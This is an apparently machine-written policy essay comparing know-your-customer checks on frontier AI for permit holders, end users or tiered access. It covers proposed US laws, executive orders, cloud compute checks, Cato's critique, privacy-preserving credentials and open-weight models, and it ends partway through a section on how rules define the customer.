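# Whether know-your-customer checks on frontier AI should cover permit holders or every end user

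## What the checks are and who could be checked

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are the steps a business takes to identify its customers, confirm their identities with evidence, and screen and monitor them for risk. Financial law requires banks to run these checks, mainly to keep out money launderers and people under sanctions. Some researchers and policymakers want similar checks for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, because a model that helps a security team find flaws in its own software can also help an intruder find them.

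The difficulty is deciding who the customer is. A bank deals directly with its account holders, but a frontier model often reaches its user through three or four companies, each of which has contracts only with those directly before and after it in the chain. Some proposals would check only the organisation that holds the permit to deploy the model, while others would check everyone who uses it. The choice determines which companies must collect identity documents, and from how many people.

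### The parts of a check

A know-your-customer check starts with identification. A person gives a name, date of birth and address, and a company gives its registered name, registration number and place of business. The business running the check then verifies these details against evidence the customer could not easily make up, for instance by comparing a passport with a live photograph or looking the company up in an official register.

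A legally registered company can be a front for someone else, so a check on an organisation also has to identify its beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. Suppose the customer is a software company in Delaware, owned by a holding company in Singapore, which is owned by one investor in a third country. That investor is the beneficial owner, but the Delaware registration may not show this. Rules usually require the customer to name anyone who owns more than a set share, and a lower threshold means more owners to trace.

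Screening compares the names of the customer and its owners with official lists. These include sanctions lists and the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply with controlled technology. The lists change, so a search result can become out of date. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 Commerce added Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, to the Entity List, along with six other companies in South-East Asia. A supplier that last searched the list for Megaspeed in October would still have had a result on file showing no match.

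The last part is continuing monitoring, in which the business checks whether the customer's behaviour fits what the customer said about itself. A bank monitors payments, while an AI company would monitor what users type and what the model answers, which reveals much more. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, outlines how this might work. The company asks what the customer wants the model for, draws up a risk profile, looks for activity that departs from it, and reports suspicious cases to the police. A genuine security firm searching for weaknesses at a bank in order to fix them would fit its profile, but an unknown entity in North Korea making the same request would not. The outline covers identity documents, purpose, risk and monitoring, but leaves out beneficial ownership and list screening, which matter most when the customer is a company.

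A login does not establish who is using a model. An email address and password identify an account, which anyone with the password can use, including a colleague or a thief. An API key, the string of characters that a customer's software sends with each request to a hosted model, is even less reliable for identifying a person, because one key may cover everyone who uses the software. A payment card is slightly better, because the bank that issued it probably checked somebody's identity at some point, but the AI company does not receive the bank's file, and the cardholder may be the user's employer or parent. A prepaid card may not be traceable to anyone. Such records can help an investigator afterwards, but the company cannot tell from them whom it is serving now.

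### One request and the companies that carry it

A doctor might ask an AI assistant on a hospital computer whether two drugs are safe together. In this example, the hospital pays a software firm for the assistant. The firm has no model of its own, so it buys access to one through a cloud marketplace, where a cloud provider resells other companies' models. A developer trained the model and supplied it to the marketplace. The doctor's question goes from the hospital to the software firm's servers, then to the cloud provider's machines, where the model runs. The answer returns by the same route.

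Each party deals with the next one in the chain and, unless a contract requires more, knows nobody beyond it. The developer knows the marketplace, and the marketplace knows at least the software firm's name and billing address. The software firm knows the hospital, which signed its contract. The hospital knows the doctor far better than any other party knows the next, because it checked her medical licence and references before she started work, but those records stay in its personnel office. The marketplace receives her question as one of thousands under the software firm's key, and the developer may never see it.

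So the most thorough identity check in the chain happens at the end furthest from the model. A provider can benefit from that check through a flow-down duty, a contract term that requires a deployer or reseller to check its own users on the provider's behalf. The software firm would then promise the marketplace that it checks hospitals, and the hospital would promise the software firm that it checks doctors. Each party would keep its own records, so the provider would have to trust these promises or audit them.

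In this example, "end user" could mean either the hospital or the doctor, because the term covers the person or organisation that finally uses the model, whether or not they have a contract with its provider. Checking the hospital would take one check on the institution and its owners, while checking individual users would require somebody to keep identity records for several thousand staff and update them whenever a shift rota or employer changed. Unless the statute defined the term, the software firm would not know what information it had to collect.

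### Deployment permits and the nearest American instruments

A deployment permit would be official permission to make a frontier model available to others. Under the usual pattern of licensing, as with banks or new medicines, a company would apply, an authority would decide by stated criteria, and release without the permit would be unlawful. No US federal statute provides for such a permit. China comes closer. Since August 2023, its rules have required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if their public generative AI services could sway opinion. In practice, this works much like a permit, but it applies to these services whether or not the model is at the frontier.

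The closest equivalent in Congress is a proposed registry. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026 with five co-sponsors, including Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would bar a "large frontier developer" from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer counts as large once it has, over 36 months, taken in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

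The statement would give the developer's names, addresses and contacts, and its owners. A privately held developer would have to name everyone with a stake of 5 per cent or more, now or in the previous five years. For a publicly traded developer the threshold would be 50 per cent, so in most cases it would name nobody. The developer would have to renew the filing every year, or sooner if a model was transferred or the information changed, and would owe $10,000 for each day it had no valid filing.

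In KYC terms, this is the state checking the developer's identity and beneficial ownership. It falls short of a permit, because a developer that files truthfully and pays the fee has met the registry's requirements, and the subsection gives the Under Secretary no ground to reject it. The developer does not have to name its customers. The hospital's software firm would not appear in the registry, because the bill's duties fall on companies that train frontier models and the firm only uses one.

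Another part of the House of Representatives bill does affect users. If the Secretary of Commerce found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could suspend or restrict it by emergency order, and could limit the order to "particular persons or categories of persons" or to particular channels of access. The order would also bind anyone who knew of it and acted in concert with the developer, which might well include a cloud marketplace. A developer that couldn't tell which of its users belonged to a category named in the order would have to cut everyone off to comply. The registry wouldn't help it identify them, because it holds no information about users.

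The bill's prospects are unclear. It had 11 co-sponsors by 18 November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Lau and colleagues, writing on 1 December, cite a Politico report that Trahan is reworking it and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The changes concern state law, incident reporting and AI systems that help build their successors; none deals with customers. Bills that have not become law lapse when the present Congress ends in January, so any new version will have to start again in a House and Senate with Democratic majorities. President Trump could still veto it, and the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes him as hostile to anything that might hinder the industry.

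In late summer, three senators worked on a draft that would go further on releases. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models and a government power to block the release of models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. These reports rely on aides, a lobbyist and others close to the talks, and the negotiators had published no text by 14 September. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported two weeks later that the talks had stalled. By November,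 Cruz was telling reporters that he hoped for common ground in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

A company that needs a permit must wait for the authority to approve its model, whereas under a blocking power it may release the model unless the authority objects. A blocking power therefore creates no permit holders, and a KYC rule written for them would apply to no one. The same is true of the draft bill that the AI company Anthropic has circulated in Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that under this draft the Commerce Department could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington. One proposal does imply advance authorisation. Crowell & Moring note that Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill with criminal penalties for AI company employees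 who deploy "unauthorized systems", though he had not introduced it as of mid-November.

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability, set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary framework for the companies that make such models. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a participating developer gives the government access to its model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and works with the government to choose those partners. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* stresses that the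 30 days come before this early release, not the public one.

On paper the order creates no permit. Section 3(c) states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also describes the order as stopping short of formal licensing. The administration finished the framework in August. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

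Adam Conner had already argued, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that the framework is voluntary in name only. He cites the export controls that the Commerce Department applied to two Anthropic models on 12 June, and OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 as a limited preview two weeks later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch but changed course at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved the broad launch. Conner concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that together they do.

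This account describes what happened to GPT-5.6 persuasively, since OpenAI held back a product and then waited for approval, but two companies in one summer are thin evidence of a system. OpenAI plausibly complied because of what had happened to Anthropic, though this is unproven. There is no public application process or published standard, so outsiders can't tell which companies have approval or on what terms. The Center for American Progress sees the main danger as a president having sole control over releases and abusing it to favour allies or punish enemies; the secrecy makes such abuse harder to see.

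OpenAI said it had told the government who was taking part in the GPT-5.6 preview. This amounted to a limited customer check, because officials learned which organisations were first to use the model, but it covered only a small group and did not identify the individuals inside those organisations. The published milestones of the separate White House accord, which six technology companies signed in September, do not include a customer check. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the milestones as external auditors by the end of 2026, and board committees and minimum internal controls by the end of January 2027. That accord is also voluntary.

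### Three possible rules

A permit-holder rule would check only the organisation authorised to deploy the model, while an end-user rule would check everyone who ultimately uses it. A tiered rule would always check organisations, but would check end users only when they sought specified dangerous capabilities, such as help finding exploitable software flaws or engineering a pathogen. Comparing a hospital with an ordinary consumer who uses the developer's own chatbot shows the differences between the three rules most clearly.

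| Rule | Hospital chain | Consumer on the developer's own app |
|---|---|---|
| Permit-holder rule | The permit holder only, which could be the developer, the marketplace or the software firm | The developer; nobody checks the consumer |
| End-user rule | The hospital, the doctor or both, depending on the definition | The consumer |
| Tiered rule | The marketplace, the software firm and the hospital; the doctor only if she seeks a listed capability | The consumer only if he or she seeks a listed capability |

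The consumer column shows a gap in the permit-holder rule. A developer that serves the public directly makes its model available to others, so it would be the permit holder. A regulator could check that developer thoroughly and still learn nothing about the people using its app, because no other organisation stands between the developer and its users. Supporters of the rule would have to show either that consumers pose little risk or that something other than an identity check addresses that risk.

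In the hospital column, the developer, the marketplace and the software firm all make the model available to somebody else, so all three might need permits, depending on how the law is drafted. The House of Representatives bill defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Read literally, that describes the software firm as well as the developer, although the bill places its duties only on developers. A permit law that borrowed the definition without that limit could require permits from every business that builds a product on a frontier model. The permit-holder rule would then cover a large number of companies and lose much of its simplicity.

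A tiered rule avoids checking the doctor who asks about drug interactions, but it needs a list of dangerous capabilities and a way to recognise requests that involve them. Somebody also has to hold the request until the check is complete. In the hospital chain, that would probably be the marketplace or the developer, neither of which has dealt with the doctor before.

### Who would check the permit holder

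The permit holder itself needs checking under any of these rules, and three parties could do it. The regulator is the obvious candidate because it can demand ownership records under threat of penalty, as the House of Representatives bill would allow, and can consult government lists that companies may not see in full. But a regulator that relies on annual filings knows the permit holder mainly through documents, and is late to learn of changes in its behaviour.

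A cloud provider sees more of a developer's day-to-day activity. BlueDot Impact describes a proposal, related to cloud customer rules drafted by American officials, for cloud providers to keep records on the AI developers that rent their machines and draw up a risk profile of each. A provider would alert the government if, say, a developer used far more computing power than its stated project needed, and the government could order the provider to cut that developer off. Some developers buy their own chips and build their own data centres, so these checks would not cover them.

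The model's provider could check a permit holder further down the chain, such as the software firm in the hospital example. It can compare what the firm said about its business with the requests that arrive under the firm's key, if the marketplace passes that information on. But the provider earns money from every customer it accepts. This arrangement also works only if the provider and the permit holder are different companies. Where one company trains a model, runs it in its own data centres and sells it directly to the public, the regulator is the only one of the three that could check it.

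## The arguments for checking the permit holder and for checking each end user

Supporters of a permit-holder rule want to examine a few companies closely and leave the public alone. Supporters of an end-user rule point out that the permit holder is seldom the one asking for help with a crime. Two hypothetical cases help show the limits of each argument.

The front company is a newly registered software firm that buys model access from an API provider, supposedly to build tools for security testers. A weapons maker under US sanctions secretly owns the firm and uses most of the access. The lone user is a man with a paid account on a coding app. He uses it to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The app's maker is honest and has a proper contract with the same API provider.

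### The case for checking the permit holder

Few organisations can train a frontier model or run one at scale, so whoever does the checking can investigate each organisation thoroughly. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, suggest that companies renting out AI computing power could borrow "enhanced due diligence" from finance. Banks use it for riskier customers, and it can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company and its beneficial owners. An investigator doing this would have a fair chance of finding the weapons maker, provided the front company needs a permit. If the front company claims to use the model only for its own work, it counts as an end user and escapes the check, because it doesn't make the model available to others. The check would also miss the lone user, because investigators would examine the coding app's maker and find nothing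 wrong.

A provider can also check a permit holder during dealings that would take place anyway. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, observe that a customer spending tens of millions of dollars on computing usually negotiates with a sales team. Such a customer probably has its ownership papers ready, since its bank requires them too. The resulting contract can include conditions, such as a flow-down duty. These conditions offer little protection against the front company, which will agree to any terms the provider sets. They are more useful against the lone user, because the API provider can require the app's maker to close the accounts of people who write malicious software, though the maker still has to notice him.

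Permit holders usually have something to lose. A regulator can fine a company with revenue and withdraw a permit it needs, so the company has a reason to comply even when the regulator isn't watching. The coding app's maker would probably monitor its users more carefully if it could lose its permit or model access over repeated ransomware cases. Penalties work less well on fronts. The front company has a small bank balance and a rented office, and its owner can abandon both.

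A provider can also end access to a hosted model at once. Egan and Heim contrast this with exported chips, which the seller cannot take back. Heim and colleagues rate closing a customer's account as highly feasible, because compute providers control the hardware and already close accounts. The front company would lose access the day somebody identified its owner. The coding app's maker can close the lone user's account without affecting anyone else, but if the API provider disables the app's key, it cuts off every honest customer too.

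The last argument for checking only permit holders is that it collects less personal data. Heim and colleagues note that privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which protect individuals, usually place fewer limits on information about companies. A company check still collects some personal details, and Egan and Heim's list includes the birth dates, home addresses and government identity numbers of key staff and beneficial owners. But that might mean a dozen people per customer instead of millions of app users. In the front company's case, those few records are the ones that matter. In the lone user's case, nobody holds his identity documents. This protects the privacy of the app's honest customers, but the police have only an email address to identify him.

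All five arguments weaken if the law defines permit holders broadly, because the regulator must then check thousands of small firms with few assets, and its checks will be shallow as a result.

### Checks on large computing customers

Egan and Heim worked out the most detailed design for checking a few large customers. They would have the US government require compute providers, mostly cloud companies, to check anyone whose use of computing power exceeds a threshold. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, which they can convert into a total number of computing operations. The initial threshold would be roughly the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were leading models in 2023. A provider might set warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. It would have to complete the check before the customer reached the threshold, or end their access.

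The customer would prove its incorporation, name its directors and beneficial owners, and explain what it wanted the computing for. A beneficial owner here is anyone who holds at least 25 per cent of the company or substantially controls it. The provider would check these details against government registers and then watch for use that did not fit the stated purpose. It would report customers who matched a high-risk profile, which might include being on the Entity List, having unexplained funding or having strong links to a country of concern.

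A customer could try to stay under the threshold by splitting one project among several accounts or cloud companies. Egan and Heim compare this with "structuring", in which bank customers break up cash deposits to avoid a reporting limit. They suggest that providers share information to catch it, possibly through private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find their shared customers without revealing the rest of their lists. They expect some customers to still hide behind shell companies, and propose spot checks by government investigators. The front company would therefore face a serious obstacle, but only if it bought enough computing to reach the threshold.

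Both papers are more about computing power than the use of finished models. Egan and Heim say that large-scale deployment is outside their scope. Heim and colleagues exclude services that offer ready-made models, although they think similar measures could help there. The software firm in the hospital example buys this kind of service.

Compute providers also see little of what their customers do. Heim and colleagues conclude that a provider can probably tell whether a large customer is training a model or running one, and can estimate how much computing the customer has used. The provider cannot see the customer's code or data without looking inside the customer's systems. A request for ransomware uses very little computing and would look like any other request. The two papers make a good case for identifying the companies that train frontier models, but they do not show that this would stop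 people from misusing those models.

Later proposals also focus on computing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would link the checks to licensing, so that only verified and approved customers could obtain enough computing to train a frontier model. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025), a Vanderbilt University report with sample legislation, includes KYC among its measures for the cloud industry. Asad Ramzanali also recommends KYC in *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* (2026), published in Issues in Science and Technology, as one of six measures that range from breaking up the largest cloud companies to limiting foreign ownership. He argues that anonymous access to large-scale computing can enable cyberattacks and unauthorised AI training. By his figures, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together take 62 per cent of cloud revenue, so they could run most of the checks.

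A visiting fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, supported Ramzanali in *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026). The reply cites Shenzhen University, which used Amazon's cloud to access Nvidia chips that Chinese organisations may not buy. Reuters found this in Chinese procurement documents. In response to the charge of surveillance, the fellow argues that cloud companies would tell the government who their customers were without sharing the customers' private content. This is a reasonable answer for rented computing, where an identity check and a billing record may be enough, but monitoring a hosted model's users for misuse means examining what they type.

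### Microsoft's proposal of May 2023

Microsoft was an early supporter of both licensing and KYC. Its white paper *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, published on 25 May 2023, called for licences to develop or deploy "highly capable" models, and for licences for the data centres that test or run them. OpenAI's Sam Altman had asked Congress for a licensing regime the week before.

The white paper divided the KYC duty between developers and data-centre operators. Developers would have to "know the cloud", meaning that they could run their models only in licensed data centres. Operators would have to know the customers accessing the models, but only in certain cases, such as sensitive uses. Microsoft said that the question of who should collect and keep the customer data needed more thought.

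Four months later, Microsoft's president, Smith (2023), went somewhat further in *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, his written testimony to a Senate subcommittee. He proposed a framework called "KY3C", under which companies would know their customers, their cloud and their content. The "content" part concerned labels on AI-generated images and video. He again applied the customer requirement first to cloud operators in high-risk or sensitive cases, but added that developers, and companies running highly sensitive applications, might also need to know their customers, depending on the scenario.

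Neither document defines "customer". Microsoft was already selling access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud to companies that built their own applications, so it probably meant those companies. On that reading, the cloud provider in the hospital chain would identify the software firm. The software firm might have to identify the hospital or the doctor if its assistant counted as a highly sensitive application. The front company's security tools would probably count as one and lead to a check, while the lone user's general-purpose coding app probably would not. Microsoft was in effect proposing a tiered rule within a licensing scheme.

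Microsoft also had a commercial interest in the outcome. GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?* pointed out that licensing could protect established companies from new competitors, and that few could match Microsoft's staff of nearly 350 people working on AI governance. Microsoft also sells data-centre capacity, and its plan would have required developers to use licensed data centres. The white paper partly answers this by saying that developers could choose from several suppliers or get their own data centres licensed. A small developer would still have to pay for the application and the staff to handle it.

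### The case for checking each end user

The person who types the request decides whether to use the answer for harm, and even a thorough check on the permit holder reveals nothing about that person. An end-user rule would require the company behind the coding app to identify the lone user. He might pass the check, because his passport could be genuine and his record clean. But knowing that the company could connect his requests to his name might deter him, and the police would have a name to investigate.

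The front company is a harder case for this argument than it seems. The end users are the weapons maker's engineers, whom the front company would present as its own staff. If the law left the deployer to check them, the front company would be checking itself. The API provider would have to check each engineer directly, and even then it might find only qualified people with genuine documents. It would learn more by finding out who owned the front company.

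An honest deployer can also serve a dishonest user without knowing it. The API provider has good reasons to trust the coding app's maker, but those reasons don't extend to the thousands of people with accounts. A flow-down duty narrows the gap if the app's maker checks its users, but it may have little incentive to do so because each extra step at sign-up drives away some paying customers. This argument doesn't apply to the front company, where the deployer itself is dishonest.

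The most practical reason for checking individuals is that it makes bans harder to evade. Someone banned from an account opened with only an email address can open another within minutes. If the lone user had shown a passport, the app could recognise him when he returned, and he would need somebody else's documents to get back in. He could still go to a competing app unless companies shared lists of banned people, which would spread sensitive accusations across the industry. The weapons maker can also get around a ban on its front company by registering a new firm. The provider can make that ban last only if it has identified the owner and checks whether new customers have the same owner.

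A permit-holder rule can help against front companies but does little about lone users, while an end-user rule does the reverse. Much of the disagreement is about whether front companies or lone users are the greater danger.

### Cato's critique

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, has published a critique of know-your-customer rules for AI. Cato lists eight premises that such rules depend on and disputes all but one, that Americans are generally free to do business and to decide for themselves what records to keep. To test the others, it imagines a Company X that wants a contract with an AI developer, Lab Y. In this example, the law requires Lab Y to ask how many accounts the company needs, what share of them will do cyber work and what that work involves. The lab must also keep the company's logs for at least 30 days.

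KYC rules are based on the assumption that some kinds of transaction are unusually risky. Cato objects that regulators would struggle to separate dangerous cyber work from routine work, since penetration testing, vulnerability research and ordinary software patching could all fall under "cyber-related activity". Companies might then avoid security work to escape scrutiny, which would weaken defences. This is a good objection to a broadly worded rule, but a weaker one to a rule that names a few capabilities or applies only to models well ahead of the rest.

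The case for the rule also depends on other remedies being inadequate. Cato lists heavier criminal penalties, better-funded enforcement and stronger cybersecurity, and says nobody has tested these rigorously enough to justify a move to KYC. Stronger cybersecurity would help against attackers nobody has identified, but penalties and enforcement require a suspect. Cato later says that American subpoenas carry little weight in some countries, and for the same reason a longer prison sentence would not deter the front company's foreign owner.

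Cato uses banking as evidence on whether collecting more information about customers reduces crime. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 and record the customer's identity. Cato says that the wider reporting system produced 28 million reports in one year and only 275 investigations by the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority. The investigation count covers only one agency, so it doesn't show how much other agencies used the reports. It does suggest that AI companies could send the government far more reports than it would read, especially if they faced fines for missing a suspicious customer.

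Cato then questions whether anyone could detect misuse precisely. It describes two people who enter the same prompt to map the services a network exposes to the internet. One is testing a rural hospital system's defences and the other belongs to a ransomware gang, but the lab cannot tell them apart by the prompt. If the lab asks what they are doing, the tester will answer truthfully and the criminal will lie, so Cato predicts that KYC "will filter for candor, more so than criminality".

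This example also supports the other side. If two prompts are identical, a lab can only distinguish them by who sent them, and it can check some of that without taking the sender's word. The hospital system could confirm that it had hired the tester. The gang member would have to invent an employer that could pass a phone call and a search of the company register. Cato's objection applies mainly to answers that nobody verifies, although Cato is right that a determined criminal could pass these checks or spread the work among several accounts and providers.

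Cato's privacy objection is more serious. Lab Y's records could reveal Company X's product plans or security flaws that its clients had not yet fixed. An intruder or a thief inside the lab could combine them with the records of thousands of other customers to learn which systems were weak and who was working on them. The records would exist only because the law required them. Banks must keep records for five years, and Cato fears that regulators would want AI logs kept for as long.

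Identity documents such as passports make a breach more damaging when they are attached to prompt logs, because a thief can see who wrote otherwise anonymous prompts. Arlazarov (2026), in *Data breaches make the case for minimizing identity data in KYC*, argues that companies should reduce the identity data that outside firms need to receive or store.

People may also stop asking legitimate questions. Cato expects many security researchers, academics and journalists who ask models how attacks work to stop, or to switch to foreign and downloadable models, if the government might review their queries. This speech objection applies mostly to an end-user rule, because checks under a permit-holder rule would identify who runs a newspaper's software supplier but not which reporter asked about ransomware.

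Cato's remaining doubts are about enforcement. It expects agencies short of money and staff to avoid difficult foreign cases and pursue startups, which find compliance harder than larger competitors do. It also worries that the law could turn AI companies into unpaid agents of the state. These risks are real, but KYC does not depend entirely on prosecutions. An API provider that learns who owns a front company can close the company's account the same day, wherever the owner lives.

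Identity checks can also exclude honest people. Help Net Security's *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic's check accepts passports, driving licences and national identity cards, but refuses photocopies, digital IDs and temporary paper documents. Someone waiting for a replacement licence who has no other accepted document could not pass. If the check protects only one feature, that person loses the feature for a few weeks. An end-user rule would shut them out of the whole model for that time, and would permanently shut out people who never obtain an accepted document.

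### Limiting what the checks collect

Supporters of KYC can answer many of these objections by proposing to check fewer people. Anthropic said it was introducing its checks for "a few use cases", according to Help Net Security. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that the company told reporters in June 2026 that a new policy on identity documents would affect only a small subset of users, whose accounts it had flagged but not banned. Under this approach, most journalists and researchers would never have to show a document. The lone user would not have to show one either until his account attracted attention, so the effectiveness of the checks would depend on how well the company detected suspicious activity.

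Companies can also delete records sooner. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, while Google's Vertex AI service normally keeps them for 90 days, or 60 for certain designated models. These periods are far shorter than the five years that Cato fears, so a thief who broke in would find much less, though investigators would also find less. If the lone user wrote his ransomware in January and the attack came in June, all these logs would be gone. A company could reduce the problem by deleting the passport image after checking it, keeping a note that the user had passed, and retaining prompts for longer only where it had already found a reason for suspicion.

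Digital credentials might let a company check one fact about a person without learning the rest. An organisation that already knows the person, such as a licensing office or a professional body, signs a digital statement containing several facts, which the person keeps on a phone. When an AI company asks whether its user is, say, a licensed security tester, the phone produces a mathematical proof that a validly signed statement contains that fact. The company checks the proof against the signer's published key and does not receive the person's name, address or date of birth.

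Some designs can also make a ban last. The credential generates a code that stays the same each time a person returns to one company but is different at every other company. The coding app could ban the lone user's code and refuse him when he came back with a new email address, without learning his name. Other companies could not use the code to track him across the internet.

This would meet much of the privacy objection, but it has drawbacks. The police could trace the lone user only if the signer kept a way to identify him, and that ability would need protection from abuse. He might also borrow a friend's phone. A sanctions check normally needs a name, so either the company would have to see one or the signer would have to do the screening. Credentials would help least with the front company, because the provider needs to see who owns it. They would also need wider acceptance, since Anthropic's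 check refuses digital and mobile IDs.

### The tiered rule and the problem of defining danger

A tiered rule is meant to combine the useful parts of both positions. The front company would always face an ownership check, while the lone user could work anonymously until he sought help with a listed capability. Cato comes close to accepting part of this idea, saying that KYC may be sensible when a developer gives a small group of partners early access to its most capable systems.

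Several proposals would check some users more strictly than others. Egan and Heim suggested light checks on all cloud customers and thorough ones for customers above the computing threshold. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would allow anonymous use of AI for education, require registration for research and experimentation, and reserve frontier systems for vetted organisations, with full logging. Taken literally, this would end public access to frontier chatbots, which is much more restrictive than checking people only when they ask for particular kinds of help.

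*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which focuses on cybersecurity, proposes that developers give capable models to defenders under conditions that depend on the risk. A security company would apply, explaining its intended use and, for higher levels of access, naming the staff involved. The developer or an outside body would run KYC checks before approving the company. Staff would then log in with physical security keys, and for the riskiest models they might have to work at secured terminals in controlled buildings. This process would be unreasonable for someone who wanted help with a spreadsheet, but a security firm might accept it in return for tools that attackers could not get.

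All of these schemes need a way to decide who belongs in which tier. A computing threshold is comparatively easy to apply because providers can count operations. But Microsoft acknowledged in 2023 that computing power is an imperfect guide to what a model can do and would probably become a worse one. It thought a threshold based on capabilities would last longer but be harder to define.

The task is harder still for individual requests, because dangerous work often consists of ordinary parts. Ransomware and backup software both need code that finds files, encrypts them and displays a message. The lone user could ask for each part in a separate conversation and assemble them himself, without mentioning ransom.

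Instead of judging requests, a regulator could list the models that require a check. *Beyond Training* describes something similar at Google, whose 60-day monitoring tier applies to named models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. A list is easy to apply because the provider always knows which model it is serving. But it would require a check on everyone who used a listed model, including the doctor with her question about drug interactions, so the tiered rule would become an end-user rule for anyone who wanted the best available model.

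If providers judge requests instead, small error rates would affect many people. Heim and colleagues cite software that was 95 per cent accurate at classifying computing jobs, and warn that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high when the consequence is a report to a regulator. Classifying prompts is a different task, but the arithmetic is similar. A service might have 10 million users, of whom 1,000 are malicious. A detector that caught 95 per cent of the malicious users and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the others would flag 950 malicious users and about 500,000 innocent ones, so only about one in 527 flagged users would be malicious.

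The harm done by half a million flags depends on what each flag leads to. Police reports would be useless to the police and frightening for the people named in them, whereas requests to show a credential would be a nuisance that most people could clear up in minutes. The rule is therefore more workable if a flag leads only to an identity check, and a report goes to the authorities only after somebody has looked at the case. The provider would still have to choose how sensitive to make its detector. It would lose customers by flagging too many people and risk penalties by flagging too few, and Cato expects providers to worry more about the penalties.

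### Models that anyone can download

Neither rule reaches people who run a model on their own computers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, the numerical values set during training, so anyone can download and use it. The user needs no account or API key, and no provider sees the requests. Cato argues that this way around KYC is cheaper than any available to bank customers and much harder to detect.

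A permit-holder rule could still require a check on a developer within the country's jurisdiction before it published the weights. After that, nobody could cut off access, because copies would exist all over the world. There would be nobody to carry out an end-user rule. The lone user could switch to a downloaded model, and nobody would see what they did with it. The front company could do the same, although it might need to rent hardware to run a large model for many engineers. Heim and colleagues think that compute providers could probably detect such large-scale use, but one person's use would be far too small to stand out.

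The objection is decisive only for capabilities that open-weight models already have. A hosted frontier model may be able to do things that no downloadable model can, and for those a check remains useful until open-weight models catch up. Whether that takes three months or a year, the check gives defenders that long to find and repair the flaws that the new model can exploit. *Asymmetry by Design* relies on similar reasoning when it proposes to give security firms access that attackers lack. An average lag across many tests would be a rough guide at best, because open-weight models might catch up at different speeds in hacking and biology.

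The lag also affects how honest users respond. A security researcher who dislikes identity checks can switch to an open-weight model, but gives up whatever the hosted model does better. Most researchers will probably accept the check if that difference is large, but many will leave if it is small. The provider will then be unable to monitor their use, and it won't have stopped criminals, who can switch just as easily. A tiered rule would therefore need a way to remove capabilities from its list as well as add them, because once an open-weight model could do the same work equally well, an identity check on the hosted model would mostly collect documents from honest users.

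## How laws and rules have defined the customer

American officials have twice written rules for checking customers of the computing power behind AI, first in a proposal in January 2024 and then in a binding rule in November 2026. Both mainly cover people and companies that rent computers. The GUARD Act, a US Senate bill on chatbots, and China's real-name rules cover end users. The texts differ on who must do the checking, whom they must check, what evidence they need, and how far down the chain of customers the duty extends.

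| Text | Who checks | Whom | On what evidence | How far down the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 proposal | US cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Foreign account holders and their beneficial owners | Documents, database checks or both | To the reseller's customer |
| November 2026 rule | Chip suppliers and data centres outside the US | Companies with ties to listed countries | "Sufficient information", with no fixed list of documents | To the customer's customer, if the customer trains or provides models for it |
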